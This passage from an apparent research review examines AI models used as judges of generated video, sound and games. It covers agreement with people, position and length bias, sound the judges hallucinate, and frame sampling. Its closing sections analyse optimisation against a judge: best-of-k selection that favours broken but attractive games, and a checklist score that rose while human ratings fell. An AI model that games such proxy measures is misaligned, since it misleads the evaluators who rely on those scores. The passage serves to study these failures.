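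The agreement rate therefore combines choices made by two methods, and the paper does not report how many choices came from each or how many pairs each judge left undecided.

| Judge | Agreement with the majority | Agreement with one person | Kendall's τ for rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 79.2% | 71.1% | 0.546 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 72.5% | 67.0% | 0.353 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.6% | 66.2% | 0.440 |
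| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 67.7% | 64.0% | 0.359 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 64.8% | 60.4% | 0.092 |
| Audio-Visual Flamingo | 58.7% | 56.8% | 0.117 |

The majority in the second column is the vote of 12 evaluators, with the thirteenth held out. For the row on people, the researchers calculated human-human agreement on the pairs that each judge had decided, then averaged the five results. This is sensible, because people probably also agree more often on the pairs that are easy for a judge.

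Qwen3-Omni agrees with people 67.0% of the time, which looks close to the 71.1% for a second person. Guessing would give 50%, and Qwen3-Omni closes about 80% of the gap between guessing and the second person, while Audio-Visual Flamingo closes about a third. The choice of model clearly matters, but the top two are too close to pick a winner, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Qwen3-Omni on the other two measures.

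A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, as the earlier example of a consensus choice showed. Under the same assumptions, if two people agree on 71.1% of pairs, a judge that always picked the consensus choice would agree with any one person on about 82%. Qwen3-Omni could therefore still improve by 15 points.

### How ORAV reaches a verdict

*ORAV* tests video generators that receive pictures, videos, sound recordings and a written instruction. In one task, the generator has to show the man in a photograph performing the basketball dunk from a video. The new video should be set on a covered outdoor court at dusk and filmed from the side by a still camera. The generator should copy the movement from the original video but not its player or setting.

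The judge in this study is a pipeline of two models. Like AVR-Eval, it separates describing from deciding, but here the deciding model also receives pictures. It works as follows:

1. **Prepare the pictures.** A program takes eight frames per second from each clip and arranges them in order, with timestamps, on at most six large panels. A 15-second clip gives 120 frames, or 20 per panel.
2. **Listen separately.** Gemini 3.1 Pro receives the sound without the picture or the name of the generator. It writes down what someone says, how closely the voice matches the reference recording, and whether the clip simply replays that recording.
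3. **Write the evidence.** GPT-6 Astra receives the instruction, the visual references, the panels and the listener's notes. For each reference, it describes what each clip did with it and only then states a preference or a tie. It also notes whether the evidence was sufficient.
4. **Check the combination.** The judge considers whether the right person performs the right action and whether the clip follows the rest of the instruction.
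5. **Apply fixed priorities.** The first priority is whether each clip is usable at all. If that doesn't separate them, the judge considers how well each fulfils the task, and it uses general quality only to break a tie.
6. **Swap the order.** The judge repeats the comparison with the clips in the opposite order. If the two verdicts conflict, the pair counts as a tie in the ranking of generators.

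In the dunk task, one clip had the correct still camera but showed an ordinary dunk. The other had a moving camera but reproduced the unusual leg movement and low ball from the reference. The judge chose the second clip whichever clip came first, because the movement mattered more to the task than the camera. A list of criteria without priorities would not have determined which clip was better.

An advantage of the separate listener is that it never receives the picture, so it can't assume a sound is present because the picture suggests it. But GPT-6 Astra gets the sound only as written notes, which it can't check or match precisely to movements. The paper excludes fine timing between sound and picture from what it has validated, so this procedure would be a poor way to check whether a jump sound plays at the moment of the jump.

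### Which pairs count towards the 86%

Five experts compared clips for 38 tasks that the researchers had set aside while developing the judge. The full procedure agreed with the experts 86.08% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with them 71.82% of the time when given the original videos and a plain prompt, which asked it to assess how faithfully each clip used the references and how good its picture and sound were.

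Each figure covers only the pairs on which that judge gave the same winner in both orders. Ties, conflicting verdicts and failed responses don't count. The two percentages therefore come from different sets of pairs, which can make one judge look better than another when it isn't.

Suppose there are 100 pairs, 20 of them very close. A cautious judge decides only the 80 easier pairs and gets 72 right, for an agreement rate of 90%. A second judge also gets 72 of the easier pairs right, but it decides the close ones too and gets ten of those right, for an agreement rate of 82%. The second judge did as well on the pairs they both decided and gave a useful answer on some of the others.

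This effect is probably small for the full procedure. In the main test of five generators, 209 of 3,280 usable comparisons, about 6%, ended as ties or order conflicts. If the share was the same in the human test and those pairs had been decided at random, agreement would have been about 84% instead of 86%. The effect on the plain prompt is harder to estimate. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had more order conflicts, leaving out those pairs raised its score more, and the real gap between the two judges is wider than 14 points.

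The clips also made the task easier. In more than a quarter of the decided pairs in the main test, one clip lost because it was unusable, often because it copied the people and setting of a reference video, and such failures are usually obvious. Sound also played a limited part, since only 99 of the benchmark's 380 tasks include a speech or music recording as a reference. The 86% therefore mostly reflects how well the judge compares pictures with instructions. The study does not report how often the five experts agreed with each other, so it is unclear how close 86% is to human level.

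### Separating the prompt from the model

The two judges in the headline comparison differ in model, evidence and prompt, so *ORAV* adds an intermediate third judge. This judge uses GPT-6 Astra with the panels and the listener's notes, but its short prompt asks only for a winner and a brief reason. Each row below compares two judges only on the pairs that both decided, which removes the selection effect.

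| What changed | Agreement before | Agreement after | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt replaced by the full protocol | 79.52% | 86.97% | 7.45 | 1.08 to 15.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with native video replaced by GPT-6 Astra with panels and notes | 71.89% | 82.09% | 10.20 | 4.48 to 17.74 |

The first row shows that the protocol helps, because the model and the evidence stayed the same. The test has only 38 tasks, so the gain could be as small as one point or as large as 16. The protocol also combines several changes, and the result doesn't show whether the benefit came from writing the evidence first, checking each reference in turn or the fixed priorities.

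The second row changes both the model and its input. GPT-6 Astra may be a better judge than Gemini 3.1 Pro, or the panels and notes may be easier to use than the original video. Giving Gemini 3.1 Pro the same panels and notes would separate the two effects.

The two gains add up to more than the 14-point headline gap because each row covers a different set of pairs. The judge with the short prompt has an agreement rate of 79.52% in one row and 82.09% in the other. Its prompt and evidence were the same in both, so the choice of pairs alone changed the rate by about 2.6 points, which is more than many of the differences between judges in published tables.

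### Training a judge on human choices

Huang and colleagues improved Qwen3-Omni as a judge by training it to compare two clips with sound directly. The resulting model, VA-Judger, scores each clip from 1 to 10 on its match to the request, the match between sound and picture, audio quality, video quality, and completeness. It then adds up the scores and picks a winner. The researchers built it mainly to train video generators.

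They collected about 10,300 pairs with human preferences. Most are deliberately difficult. In 9,146 pairs, the same generator made both clips from the same request, and only the random starting point differed. People chose the better clip and marked which of the five qualities explained their choice.

Training had three stages. The model first learned the answer format from Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to the easy pairs. It then learned from difficult pairs. Gemini was often wrong on these, so the researchers kept only the 4,436 answers that named the clip people preferred and gave it a higher score on every quality that people had marked.

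In the last stage, the model wrote its own answers, and a program rewarded those that matched people's choices:

reward = ½ × (1 if the winner is correct, otherwise 0) + ½ × (share of marked qualities on which the preferred clip scores higher)

Suppose a person preferred clip A for its audio quality and its match to the request. An answer that chose A but scored it higher only on audio quality would earn ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. The scoring therefore rewarded correct judgments on each criterion as well as the correct choice of winner.

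The test used 1,150 pairs that were not in the training data. The familiar generators are those that made the training clips, and the unfamiliar ones are commercial models such as Sora 2, Veo 3.1 and Kling 2.6. The table also includes CLAP and a combination of seven older metrics.

| Judge | Easy pairs (400) | Familiar generators (250) | Unfamiliar generators (500) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
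| Qwen3-Omni before training | 63.25% | 54.80% | 55.00% | 57.83% |
| VA-Judger | 76.25% | 66.00% | 63.40% | 68.43% |
| Seven older metrics combined | 67.00% | 58.00% | 52.40% | 58.70% |
| CLAP | 51.25% | 52.00% | 66.20% | 57.91% |

Training added 10.6 points overall and 8.4 points on unfamiliar generators, so the model had learned more than patterns specific to the generators it trained on. Before training, Qwen3-Omni was barely better than guessing on difficult pairs. Asking it to write out its reasoning made little difference, raising its overall score from 56.61% to 57.83%.

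The Qwen3-Omni Captioner, another version of the model made for describing content, fell from 56.00% to 49.30% when it had to reason before answering. It still scored 56.76% on its readable answers, so nearly all of the loss came from answers that did not state a valid choice. A poor output format can therefore lower a score by as much as a good protocol raises it.

The most surprising result is that CLAP scored 66.20% on unfamiliar generators, ahead of VA-Judger. CLAP compares the sound with the request and never receives the picture. The difference is 14 pairs out of 500, too few to show that CLAP is better, but a judge with access to the whole clip should have had a clear advantage.

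One explanation is that a simple cue separates the commercial generators. If people preferred generators whose sound followed the request closely, CLAP would do well without judging the whole clip. The result for another metric, which scores how professional the audio sounds, fits this explanation. It agreed with people on only 36.2% of the same pairs, so always choosing the lower-scoring clip would have matched them on 63.8%, also about as often as VA-Judger. Neither rule worked well on the familiar generators, so neither is a safe substitute for a judge. Evaluators should still run a few metrics that take little compute alongside an omni-modal judge, to see how much of the judge's agreement with people a simple cue could explain.

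VA-Judger's 68.43% and *ORAV*'s 86.08% don't show which judge is better. VA-Judger's lower figure covers every pair, and any unreadable answer counts as wrong. The pairs from familiar generators were also much closer, since the same model made both clips. To compare the judges, someone would have to run both on the same pairs and require a choice each time.

### Two benchmarks called Omni-RewardBench

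Two unrelated benchmarks share the name Omni-RewardBench. Neither tests judges on choosing between two clips with sound, but both show how the form of the question affects a judge's answers.

The first, from *Omni-Reward* in October 2025, is the broader of the two. Its 3,725 pairs cover images, 3D objects, video and audio, with video and audio kept separate. Each pair comes with a written criterion, so which of two clips wins can depend on what the user cares about. Three people labelled every pair, and the researchers discarded pairs on which the labellers' preferences conflicted.

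The best existing model in that test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was right on 66.54% of comparisons when a tie was a possible answer. A judge the researchers trained reached 65.36% with ties and 73.68% without them. Leaving out ties raised that judge's accuracy by about eight points, roughly as much as the full protocol gained over a short prompt in the clip test. Existing models did poorly on some tasks, including generated audio.

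*Omni-RewardBench* (Chan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for a set of 1,375 questions about pictures or videos with sound. The judge compares two written answers to each question. In one question, the judge sees a window, hears something sliding and is asked what is happening. It must prefer the answer that someone is pulling the window to the answer that someone is pulling a door. The questions test whether the judge can combine sound and picture, but unlike a choice of the more enjoyable clip, they usually have a correct answer.

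Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people most often, at 83.81% averaged over both orders of the two answers. Most models did better when they compared two answers than when they scored each one separately. With separate scores, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to 71.92%, and Qwen-Omni-7B fell from 74.03% to 54.76%. Part of the drop is due to equal scores, which counted as errors. Four models did better with separate scores, two of them by a lot. InternVL-3-2B rose from 43.52% to 66.76%, and Kimi-Audio rose from 55.49% to 70.83%. Evaluators should therefore test both methods with the model they plan to use.

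Chan and colleagues also tested models that can't process sound by giving them an audio model's written description of it. GPT-4o reached 81.85% this way, two points below Gemini 2.5 Flash. This supports using a separate audio model, at least for questions about what a sound is. But the labels may favour this method, because most of the AI models that first ranked the answers also worked from written descriptions, and people then kept only the clear cases. A short description such as "the sound of a sliding window" also leaves out exactly when the sound starts.

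## What does the judge ignore, and what sways it unduly?

An omni-modal judge can base its verdict on the picture even when it receives the soundtrack. If a recording shows a character collecting a coin, the model can infer that a chime played, because most platform games have one, and then praise a sound effect that was late or missing. The inference is usually right, so the judge's rate of agreement with people drops only slightly. Suppose sound decides people's choices in 20% of pairs. A judge that picks at random on those pairs and matches people on 75% of the others still agrees with them on 70% overall.

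A verdict can also change when neither candidate has become better or worse, for example because the candidates swapped places.

### What models report when the sound is wrong

Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Speaks for Sound*, used videos of accidents, such as falls and skiing crashes, where the picture strongly suggests a sound. They removed the sound, replaced it with another video's soundtrack, or moved it earlier or later. They then asked models whether the video had sound, whether the sound matched the picture and whether it was in sync. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the original and edited clips.

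| Model | Timing, original | Timing, shifted | Sound present, original | Sound present, silenced | Sound matches, original | Sound matches, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.9 | 46.5 | 100.0 | 13.4 | 93.6 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 100.0 | 1.4 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 75.4 | 37.3 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 83.8 | 13.7 | 100.0 | 19.0 | 95.8 | 4.9 |
| Ming-Omni-2.0 | 54.2 | 20.1 | 95.7 | 54.9 | 90.1 | 15.5 |

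The models mostly reported sound that fit the picture, even when the clip had no such sound. Five of the six models tested described matching sound for more than 80% of the silenced clips. Qwen3-Omni got the timing of every original clip right only because it almost always answered that the sound was in sync. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected some of the clips whose sound had been shifted, but it was also wrong about many clips that were in sync.

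*SyncRA* (2026) found the same bias in several versions of Qwen3-Omni. Half of the test clips had their sound shifted by two seconds, yet every version answered "in sync" on 97% to 99% of the clips. Balanced accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. The probabilities behind the original model's answers were no more informative, so using them instead would not have helped an evaluator.

One possible cause is that developers often build omni-modal models on top of vision-language models. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) compared InternOmni, given picture and sound, with the vision-language model it was built on, given only the picture. Their outputs were very similar, and about 71% of sound-related tokens showed no shift from the older model. This suggests a cause for InternOmni but doesn't show that it applies to other models.

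Training can reduce the problem. Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni on about 10,000 examples to prefer answers that fitted the actual soundtrack. Its accuracy on timing rose from 34.3% to 83.1% on their own clips, but only from 36.8% to 56.4% on a separate test. Training on timing did little to improve accuracy on clips with silenced or swapped soundtracks, which needed their own training examples. With those added, average accuracy across the three kinds of edit rose by 28 percentage points.

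In all these tests, the questions were about one clip at a time. A pairwise judge might notice a missing soundtrack more easily, because the other candidate has one.

### Models can still use the timing of speech

In *Omni2Web*, Han, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a task that is almost impossible without sound. People recorded their screens while asking aloud for changes to a web page, using phrases like "move this below that" and pointing with the cursor. The model had to write out each instruction in full, which meant matching the word "this" to the cursor's position when it was spoken. Its score, out of 100, gave equal weight to finding the right part of the page and the right action.

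The researchers then shifted the sound by five seconds in 300 recordings. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score fell from 47.65 to 35.99, and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus's fell from 48.39 to 34.66. Most of the loss was in finding the right part of the page. The spoken words had not changed, so both models must have been using the timing of the words.

This task differed from judging, and the result is consistent with the poor scores for detecting shifted sound. *SyncRA* treats linking sound to picture and reporting that they are out of sync as separate abilities. A judge may therefore follow a narrated demonstration of a web page but miss an explosion that plays two seconds late.

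Timing information in text can also help a model that can't process sound. Han and colleagues gave two vision-language models frames and a transcript, then added the start and end time of each instruction. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 8.76 points and Grok 4.6 gained 14.98. A separate listener like the one in *ORAV* could also add times to its notes.

### Conflicting inputs

In *OmniPlay*, Bie, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models play games that required several inputs at once. In one game, models had to navigate a maze using a picture, spoken directions and a text description of their position. The researchers then made the spoken directions or the text contradict the other inputs.

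Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency score fell from 89.4% to 43.3% with false speech and to 32.2% with false text. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score stayed near 89% with false speech but dropped to 48.1% with false text. Qwen2.5-Omni, the model in AVR-Eval, fell from 45.9% to zero with false speech.

Removing an input sometimes helped. MiniCPM-o 2.6 rose from 48.8% to 81.4% without the picture. Qwen2.5-Omni rose from 31.6% to 60.2% without the text but fell to zero without the sound, so it depended completely on the spoken directions. Models may use speech much better than they use crashes, chimes and music, which matter more in most games.

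These models are now old. Two newer ones, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, each scored highest in *Omni2Web* when given the original picture and sound. Gemini scored 47.46 with these inputs, 38.06 with silent video and a transcript, and 18.18 with the transcript alone. So an extra input no longer has to lower performance. Conflicting inputs still cause problems for models from 2026, as the silenced and swapped videos show.

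### Testing whether a judge uses the sound

Jolicoeur-Martineau tested shortened versions of AVR-Eval, but none of them left out the sound. The full version's success against broken animations could therefore come entirely from the picture, since a black screen is easy to recognise without sound.

An evaluator could find out by making the same three edits to a judge's recordings:

- Remove the sound from both candidates and count how many verdicts change.
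- Swap the soundtracks between the candidates. If one game has much better music, some verdicts should follow the music to the other game.
- Pair a recording with a copy of itself in which the sound starts two seconds late. The original should win.

The third edit shows most clearly whether a judge ignores the sound, because the pictures in each pair are identical. A judge that ignores the sound can't do better than 50% when it compares each pair in both orders. In the first two edits, an unchanged verdict may be correct, because one game can be better whatever its sound.

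The evaluator should first check that the sound reaches the model. *SocialOmni* (2026) accessed Gemini through a relay that accepted sampled frames but did not pass on the audio track, so Gemini was tested without sound even though it can process it. Asking the judge to repeat a word spoken over a black screen would reveal this problem in one request.

### What falls between the frames

Suppose a character disappears for 200 milliseconds and the judge receives one frame per second. The fault is visible for a fifth of the time between frames, so the judge will miss it about 80% of the time. If the fault lasts *d* seconds, can start at any moment and is shorter than the gap between frames, then at *f* frames per second

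P(missed) = 1 − d × f

A 200-millisecond flicker has a 60% chance of falling between sampled frames at two frames per second and a 20% chance at four. At five or more, at least one frame will contain it.

A fault that recurs at irregular times is easier to catch. If a character flickers out five times at irregular intervals, a judge that sees one frame per second would miss every flicker about 33% of the time. If the character instead disappears exactly once a second, either every sampled frame shows the fault or none does. If every frame shows it, the character seems to be missing from the whole game.

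More frames don't guarantee that the model will understand what happened. *Moment-Video* (2026) tested models on very brief events. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26.9% of questions correctly at one frame per second and 38.3% at five, but did slightly worse at eight and 16 than at five. For the open models, people checked 300 questions and found that the frames sampled at eight per second nearly always contained enough evidence to answer them, yet the models answered only 21% to 32% of those questions correctly.

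Studies of judges also give mixed results. *LabInstruct* (2026) had models score generated videos of laboratory procedures, and *RoboJudge* (2026) did the same for videos of robots. *VideoScore2* (2025) tested a model trained to score generated videos, and *WorldReasonBench* scored the output of six video generators. The table shows what changed with the frame rate. None of these figures measures the use of sound.

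| Test | Measure | 2 frames per second | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LabInstruct*, GPT-5.6 Sol | Average score awarded | 22.6 | 30.7 | 35.2 |
| *WorldReasonBench* | Average score awarded | 34.9% | 37.2% | 37.6% |
| *RoboJudge*, GPT-5.5 | Correlation with reference scores | 0.620 | 0.618 | 0.620 |
| *RoboJudge*, Qwen3.5-9B | Correlation with reference scores | 0.363 | 0.401 | No further gain |
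| *VideoScore2* | Accuracy | 44.35% | 43.09% | 40.02% |

The first two rows show that the judges became more generous, but not that they became more accurate. In the other three rows, raising the rate from two to four frames helped one judge, made no difference to another and slightly hurt the third. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the other judge in *LabInstruct*, gave almost the same average at every rate.

A change in how generously a judge scores largely cancels out in a pairwise comparison. The same three video generators scored highest on *LabInstruct* at every frame rate. But the scores GPT-5.6 Sol gave rose more for two of them than for the third, so a different frame rate could still reverse a close comparison. Both recordings should at least have the same frame rate.

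Raising the rate to eight frames per second is unlikely to solve the problem for games, because Liang and colleagues found that extra frames did not reliably help Qwen3-Omni with fast detail. A short program could instead compare every frame of the original 60-frames-per-second recording and flag sudden disappearances, and the model could then decide whether they look deliberate.

### The order of the candidates

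Position bias is large in several recent tests. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), judges compared videos edited by people with videos edited by AI. Being shown first gave a video an advantage of 17.7 percentage points, more than the 12.1-point advantage that AI edits had over human ones.

Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't correct position bias. Gemini 3 Pro gave the same verdict in 83% to 87% of repeated comparisons, so repetition mostly repeats the bias too. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) measures the effects of repetition and order separately for edited images. Qwen3.5 reversed its verdict on 10.5% of pairs when it received the same prompt again and on 60.9% when the images swapped places.

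Earlier models that judged speech were also swayed by the order of the recordings. In *AudioJudge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-Audio which of two speakers was faster, presenting each pair in both orders. It chose whichever recording came second both times in 49.2% of pairs, and whichever came first both times in only 1.1%. When asked which recording of English speech was more natural, the same model favoured the first in 33.5% of pairs and the second in 5.0%. Because the direction of the bias depends on the question, an evaluator can't measure it once and subtract it from every result. The bias also grew as the recordings became closer in quality.

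Researchers have tested several remedies:

- **Keep only consistent verdicts.** This can leave few pairs. For Qwen3.5's image judgements, at most 39% would remain. The discarded verdicts may be nearly worthless anyway. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges of text matched the correct answer on 60% to 69% of stable pairs but only 47% to 51% of those that flipped.
- **Combine the strength of the preference in both orders.** Suppose a judge gives image A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second. The average is 65%, so A wins even though the two verdicts conflict. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) tested this on 729 pairs of images. One judge picked the image people preferred 86.6% of the time when it came first and 45.1% when it came second. Combining the orders gave 70.1%, compared with 65.8% for a single verdict in a random order. The judge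 was still wrong on about 30% of pairs, and another judge with little bias gained nothing.
- **Train the judge on pairs.** *AesRM* (2026), a model trained to compare the look of two videos, changed its preference after an order swap on fewer than 20% of pairs, and on about 10% in one of its two tests.

Another approach is to take a majority vote over several comparisons, each with the candidates in random order, as *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) does for answers about videos. But over eight comparisons, random ordering puts each candidate first exactly four times only 27% of the time. Using each order four times avoids the imbalance without adding comparisons.

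Manakul and colleagues recommend checking both orders but did not test how much position bias would remain. They found that joining the two recordings into one audio file, with a cue between them, raised accuracy on speaking rate from 46.9% to 54.2%. They measured position bias only with separate files, so it is unclear whether joining them also reduces the bias.

In their 2025 test, Pu and colleagues swapped the order of each pair to limit this bias. They also found that models given a list of general criteria often called a tie between pieces of generated content when people preferred one. GPT-4o's agreement with people on edited videos was 79.0% when it judged them overall and 2.3% when it used the criteria, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's was about 90% with both methods. Both models are obsolete, but the result is a good reason to count a new judge's ties before and after any change to its prompt.

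### Favouring the judge's own model family

A judge might prefer work by models from its own developer, either because it recognises their style or because it learned similar preferences. Comparing its scores with those of other judges can reveal this, but scores may also differ because one judge is stricter than the others.

Han and colleagues had three models judge the same 300 web-editing tasks. The judges read the page's code, so the results do not apply directly to recordings. The researchers found no consistent advantage for models from a judge's own family. The next table gives the scores from Gemini 3.1 Pro and the average from the other two judges, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-v4-pro.

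| Model that edited the page | Score from Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average from the other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 51.44 | 50.01 | +1.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.28 | 43.97 | +1.31 |
| Kimi-K3 | 43.65 | 43.91 | −0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.56 | 39.24 | −4.68 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 32.35 | 36.66 | −4.31 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 16.42 | 25.92 | −9.50 |

The +1.43 for Gemini 3.5 Flash is not clear evidence of favouritism, because the Gemini judge scored GPT-5.6 Sol almost as generously and scored its own work about as harshly as Qwen's. The judge spread its scores more widely, giving weak models lower marks. A pairwise test could likewise check whether the judge prefers its own family more often than other judges do on the same pairs.

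The usual precaution is to use a panel of judges from different developers. In *SocialOmni*, using the Gemini judge alone moved one system by as many as five places from its rank under all three judges. Removing any one judge from the panel moved no system by more than one place, and removing judges from a system's own family left the order unchanged. The researchers warn that this doesn't rule out a family bias. A panel also will not correct a bias that all its judges share but people don't.

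### Length and polish

The effect of length is easiest to see in pairs that people rate as ties. Manakul and colleagues took tied pairs of spoken answers in which one answer was longer. GPT-4o-Audio preferred the longer answer in 49.3% of these pairs and the shorter one in 37.9%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 44.7% and 34.6%. The bias had little effect on how the models ranked whole systems, because it applied mainly to close pairs and did not favour any particular system. The researchers suggest adjusting for length in the prompt or afterwards, but they tested neither.

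These figures are for speech and may not carry over to code. AVR-Eval's judge never receives the code, so longer code can't sway it directly. A judge that reads the source could assume that a game with 2,000 lines of code is richer than one with 500. An evaluator could measure this by adding unused functions to one candidate without changing how the program runs. If verdicts then change more often than they do when the original comparison is repeated, the additional changes are due to the extra code.

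*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports that vision-language judges give too much weight to how informative an answer is, and links this to their reliance on text. AVR-Eval's text reviewer relies on written descriptions, so it might likewise favor a game with a long, detailed description over one with a short description. Asking for descriptions of equal length would be an easy precaution.

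Visual polish is harder to classify as a bias, because good graphics are a real merit and one of AVR-Eval's criteria. They become a problem when they raise the marks for other criteria. To test for this, an evaluator could make two versions of a game that differ only in their artwork and have the judge mark each criterion separately. The better-looking version should get a higher mark for visual design, but if its mark for correct behaviour is also higher, the judge is treating attractive graphics as evidence that the game works. Repeating the test on a game that can't be finished because a door never opens would show whether better artwork can hide a fault that serious.

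## What happens when a system is optimised against the judge?

A judge that agrees with people on 82% of pairs can still pick a broken game most of the time when it chooses the best of ten drafts. The agreement rate is measured on ordinary pairs, most of which don't involve the judge's weaknesses. Choosing the highest-rated draft favours whatever the judge overrates. Training a coding model on the judge's verdicts can make the model produce more of the games that the judge overrates.

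### Choosing the best of several drafts

Suppose 90% of a coding model's games work, and the other 10% look superb but have a locked door that nobody can open. The judge prefers these broken games to every working one and makes no other mistakes. Among random pairs, 18% have exactly one broken game (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). The judge gets all of these wrong and the rest right, so its agreement rate is 82%.

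When this judge chooses from *k* drafts, it picks a broken game whenever there is one among them:

P(broken game chosen) = 1 − 0.9^k

| Drafts | Chance that the judge picks a broken game |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |

A game chosen at random would be broken 10% of the time, however many drafts there were. If the fault were rarer, the problem would still appear, but only with more drafts. If 1% of drafts had the fault, the judge would agree with people on 98% of pairs, but when choosing from 100 drafts it would still pick a broken game 63% of the time.

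Random errors do less damage, although they exaggerate the gain. Statisticians call this the winner's curse: the draft with the highest score is probably good, but it has probably also been lucky. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the average size of the exaggeration when scores follow a normal distribution:

overstatement = (1 − h) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and *h* is the share of their variance that reflects real differences in quality. κ is the average value of the largest of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.03 for four drafts and 1.77 for 16. Suppose real quality and the judge's errors each have a standard deviation of 10 points. Then σ is 14.1 and *h* is 0.5. On average, the top-scoring of four drafts scores 14.6 points above the mean but is only 7.3 points better in quality. With 16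 drafts, the figures are 25.0 and 12.5. Choosing the top-scoring draft is worthwhile here, but half of the apparent gain comes from the judge's errors.

Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept each rewrite that scored higher on a small set of questions. The final score overstated accuracy on other questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

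An evaluator of games can do something similar by recording new plays of the chosen draft, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky recording. This won't help with the locked door, because a judge that overrates attractive games will overrate them in new recordings too.

The usual accuracy figures can also hide a judge's weakness at selection. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 requests. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but choosing its top-scored answer captured only 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought over a random one. Much of the correlation arose because some requests got better answers than others, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same request. Within a single request, the correlation was 0.27, and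 about two thirds of pairs had equal scores.

In a separate test with two answers per request, comparing the answers directly captured 61.2% of the possible improvement, while scoring each one individually captured 21.1%. That favours a pairwise judge such as AVR-Eval, but Landesberg also found that direct comparison did not always do better with four answers. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a test of judges for AI research agents, likewise reports that judges are less accurate at finding the one sound result among several flawed ones than at comparing a single pair. An evaluator who plans to choose from ten drafts should therefore test the judge on sets of ten.

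### AVR-Agent: the same judge in both roles

Jolicoeur-Martineau used AVR-Eval both to choose drafts and to score the results. In AVR-Agent, a coding model picks up to 50 images, sounds and 3D models from a library and writes a game or animation. In half the settings, the coding model wrote five or ten drafts and AVR-Eval chose one. The coding model then revised the program repeatedly, using error messages from the browser and, in half the settings, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's comments on a recording of the program. The tests covered nine coding models, five games and five animations.

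AVR-Eval chose the final version over the first draft in 64.7% of 1,440 comparisons (95% interval 62.2% to 67.1%). In comparisons between settings, starting from the best of several drafts had an odds ratio of 1.32, which would turn an even chance of winning into about 57%. These runs had only half as many planned revisions, so the extra drafts apparently helped more than the revisions they replaced. Audio-visual feedback had an odds ratio of 1.01 and the asset library had one of 0.96, and neither effect was significant.

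The circularity matters most for the choice of drafts. Suppose AVR-Eval preferred louder music and people didn't care about volume. It would prefer the best of *k* drafts to another random draft with probability k / (k + 1), which is 83% for five drafts and 91% for ten. People would prefer the chosen draft half the time. Later revisions would weaken the effect, but a win rate as low as 57% could come entirely from a preference that people don't share.

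The published win rates can be separated by setting. Each figure below is the share of comparisons that the final version won against the first draft, averaged over the nine coding models, with and without the library.

| Drafts | Without audio-visual feedback | With audio-visual feedback |
|---|---|---|
| One | 61.1% | 61.1% |
| Best of five or ten | 66.9% | 69.4% |

In the top-left cell, AVR-Eval chose no draft and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave no comments, yet the final version still won 61.1% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on the judge helping to make the game. However, the coding model's instructions included the judge's criteria, so it may still have tailored the game to them. Circularity could explain the further six to eight points in the bottom row.

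The feedback came from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the same omni-modal model that AVR-Eval uses, so it could have steered the coding models towards output that the judge prefers, but there is little sign that it did. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that written feedback is not enough or that the coding models have not been trained to use it. The feedback may also have been poor, since Qwen2.5-Omni-7B describes recordings badly.

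A small set of human ratings would have settled the main question. With votes on 200 pairs of first drafts and final versions, the standard error would have been about 3.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 65% from 50%. A second set of votes, on drafts that AVR-Eval had chosen and drafts it had rejected, would have shown whether it chose well.

A different AI judge would be a weaker check because models make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured this on questions with known answers and reports that judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own developer, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would also have given.

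### When a better score made the games worse

*AAAWorld*, the study in which people played and rated generated 3D games, shows what can happen when developers optimise for the wrong measure. GPT-6 Astra built 30 starting games, one for each of 15 tasks with each of two coding programs, Codex and OpenCode. It then revised each game three times under each of four kinds of instruction, producing 360 further versions. The table shows the average change from the first round to the fourth. Both scales run from 0 to 100.

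| What the model received before each revision | Checklist score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions to extend, test and polish the game | +2.30 | −0.25 |
| Report from the automatic checklist | +3.97 | −3.35 |
| Notes from experienced developers | +2.51 | +3.21 |
| Players' ratings and comments | +2.93 | +5.06 |

The checklist score rose in every row, and it rose most where the human rating fell. A team choosing by checklist score alone would have picked the worst of the four methods.

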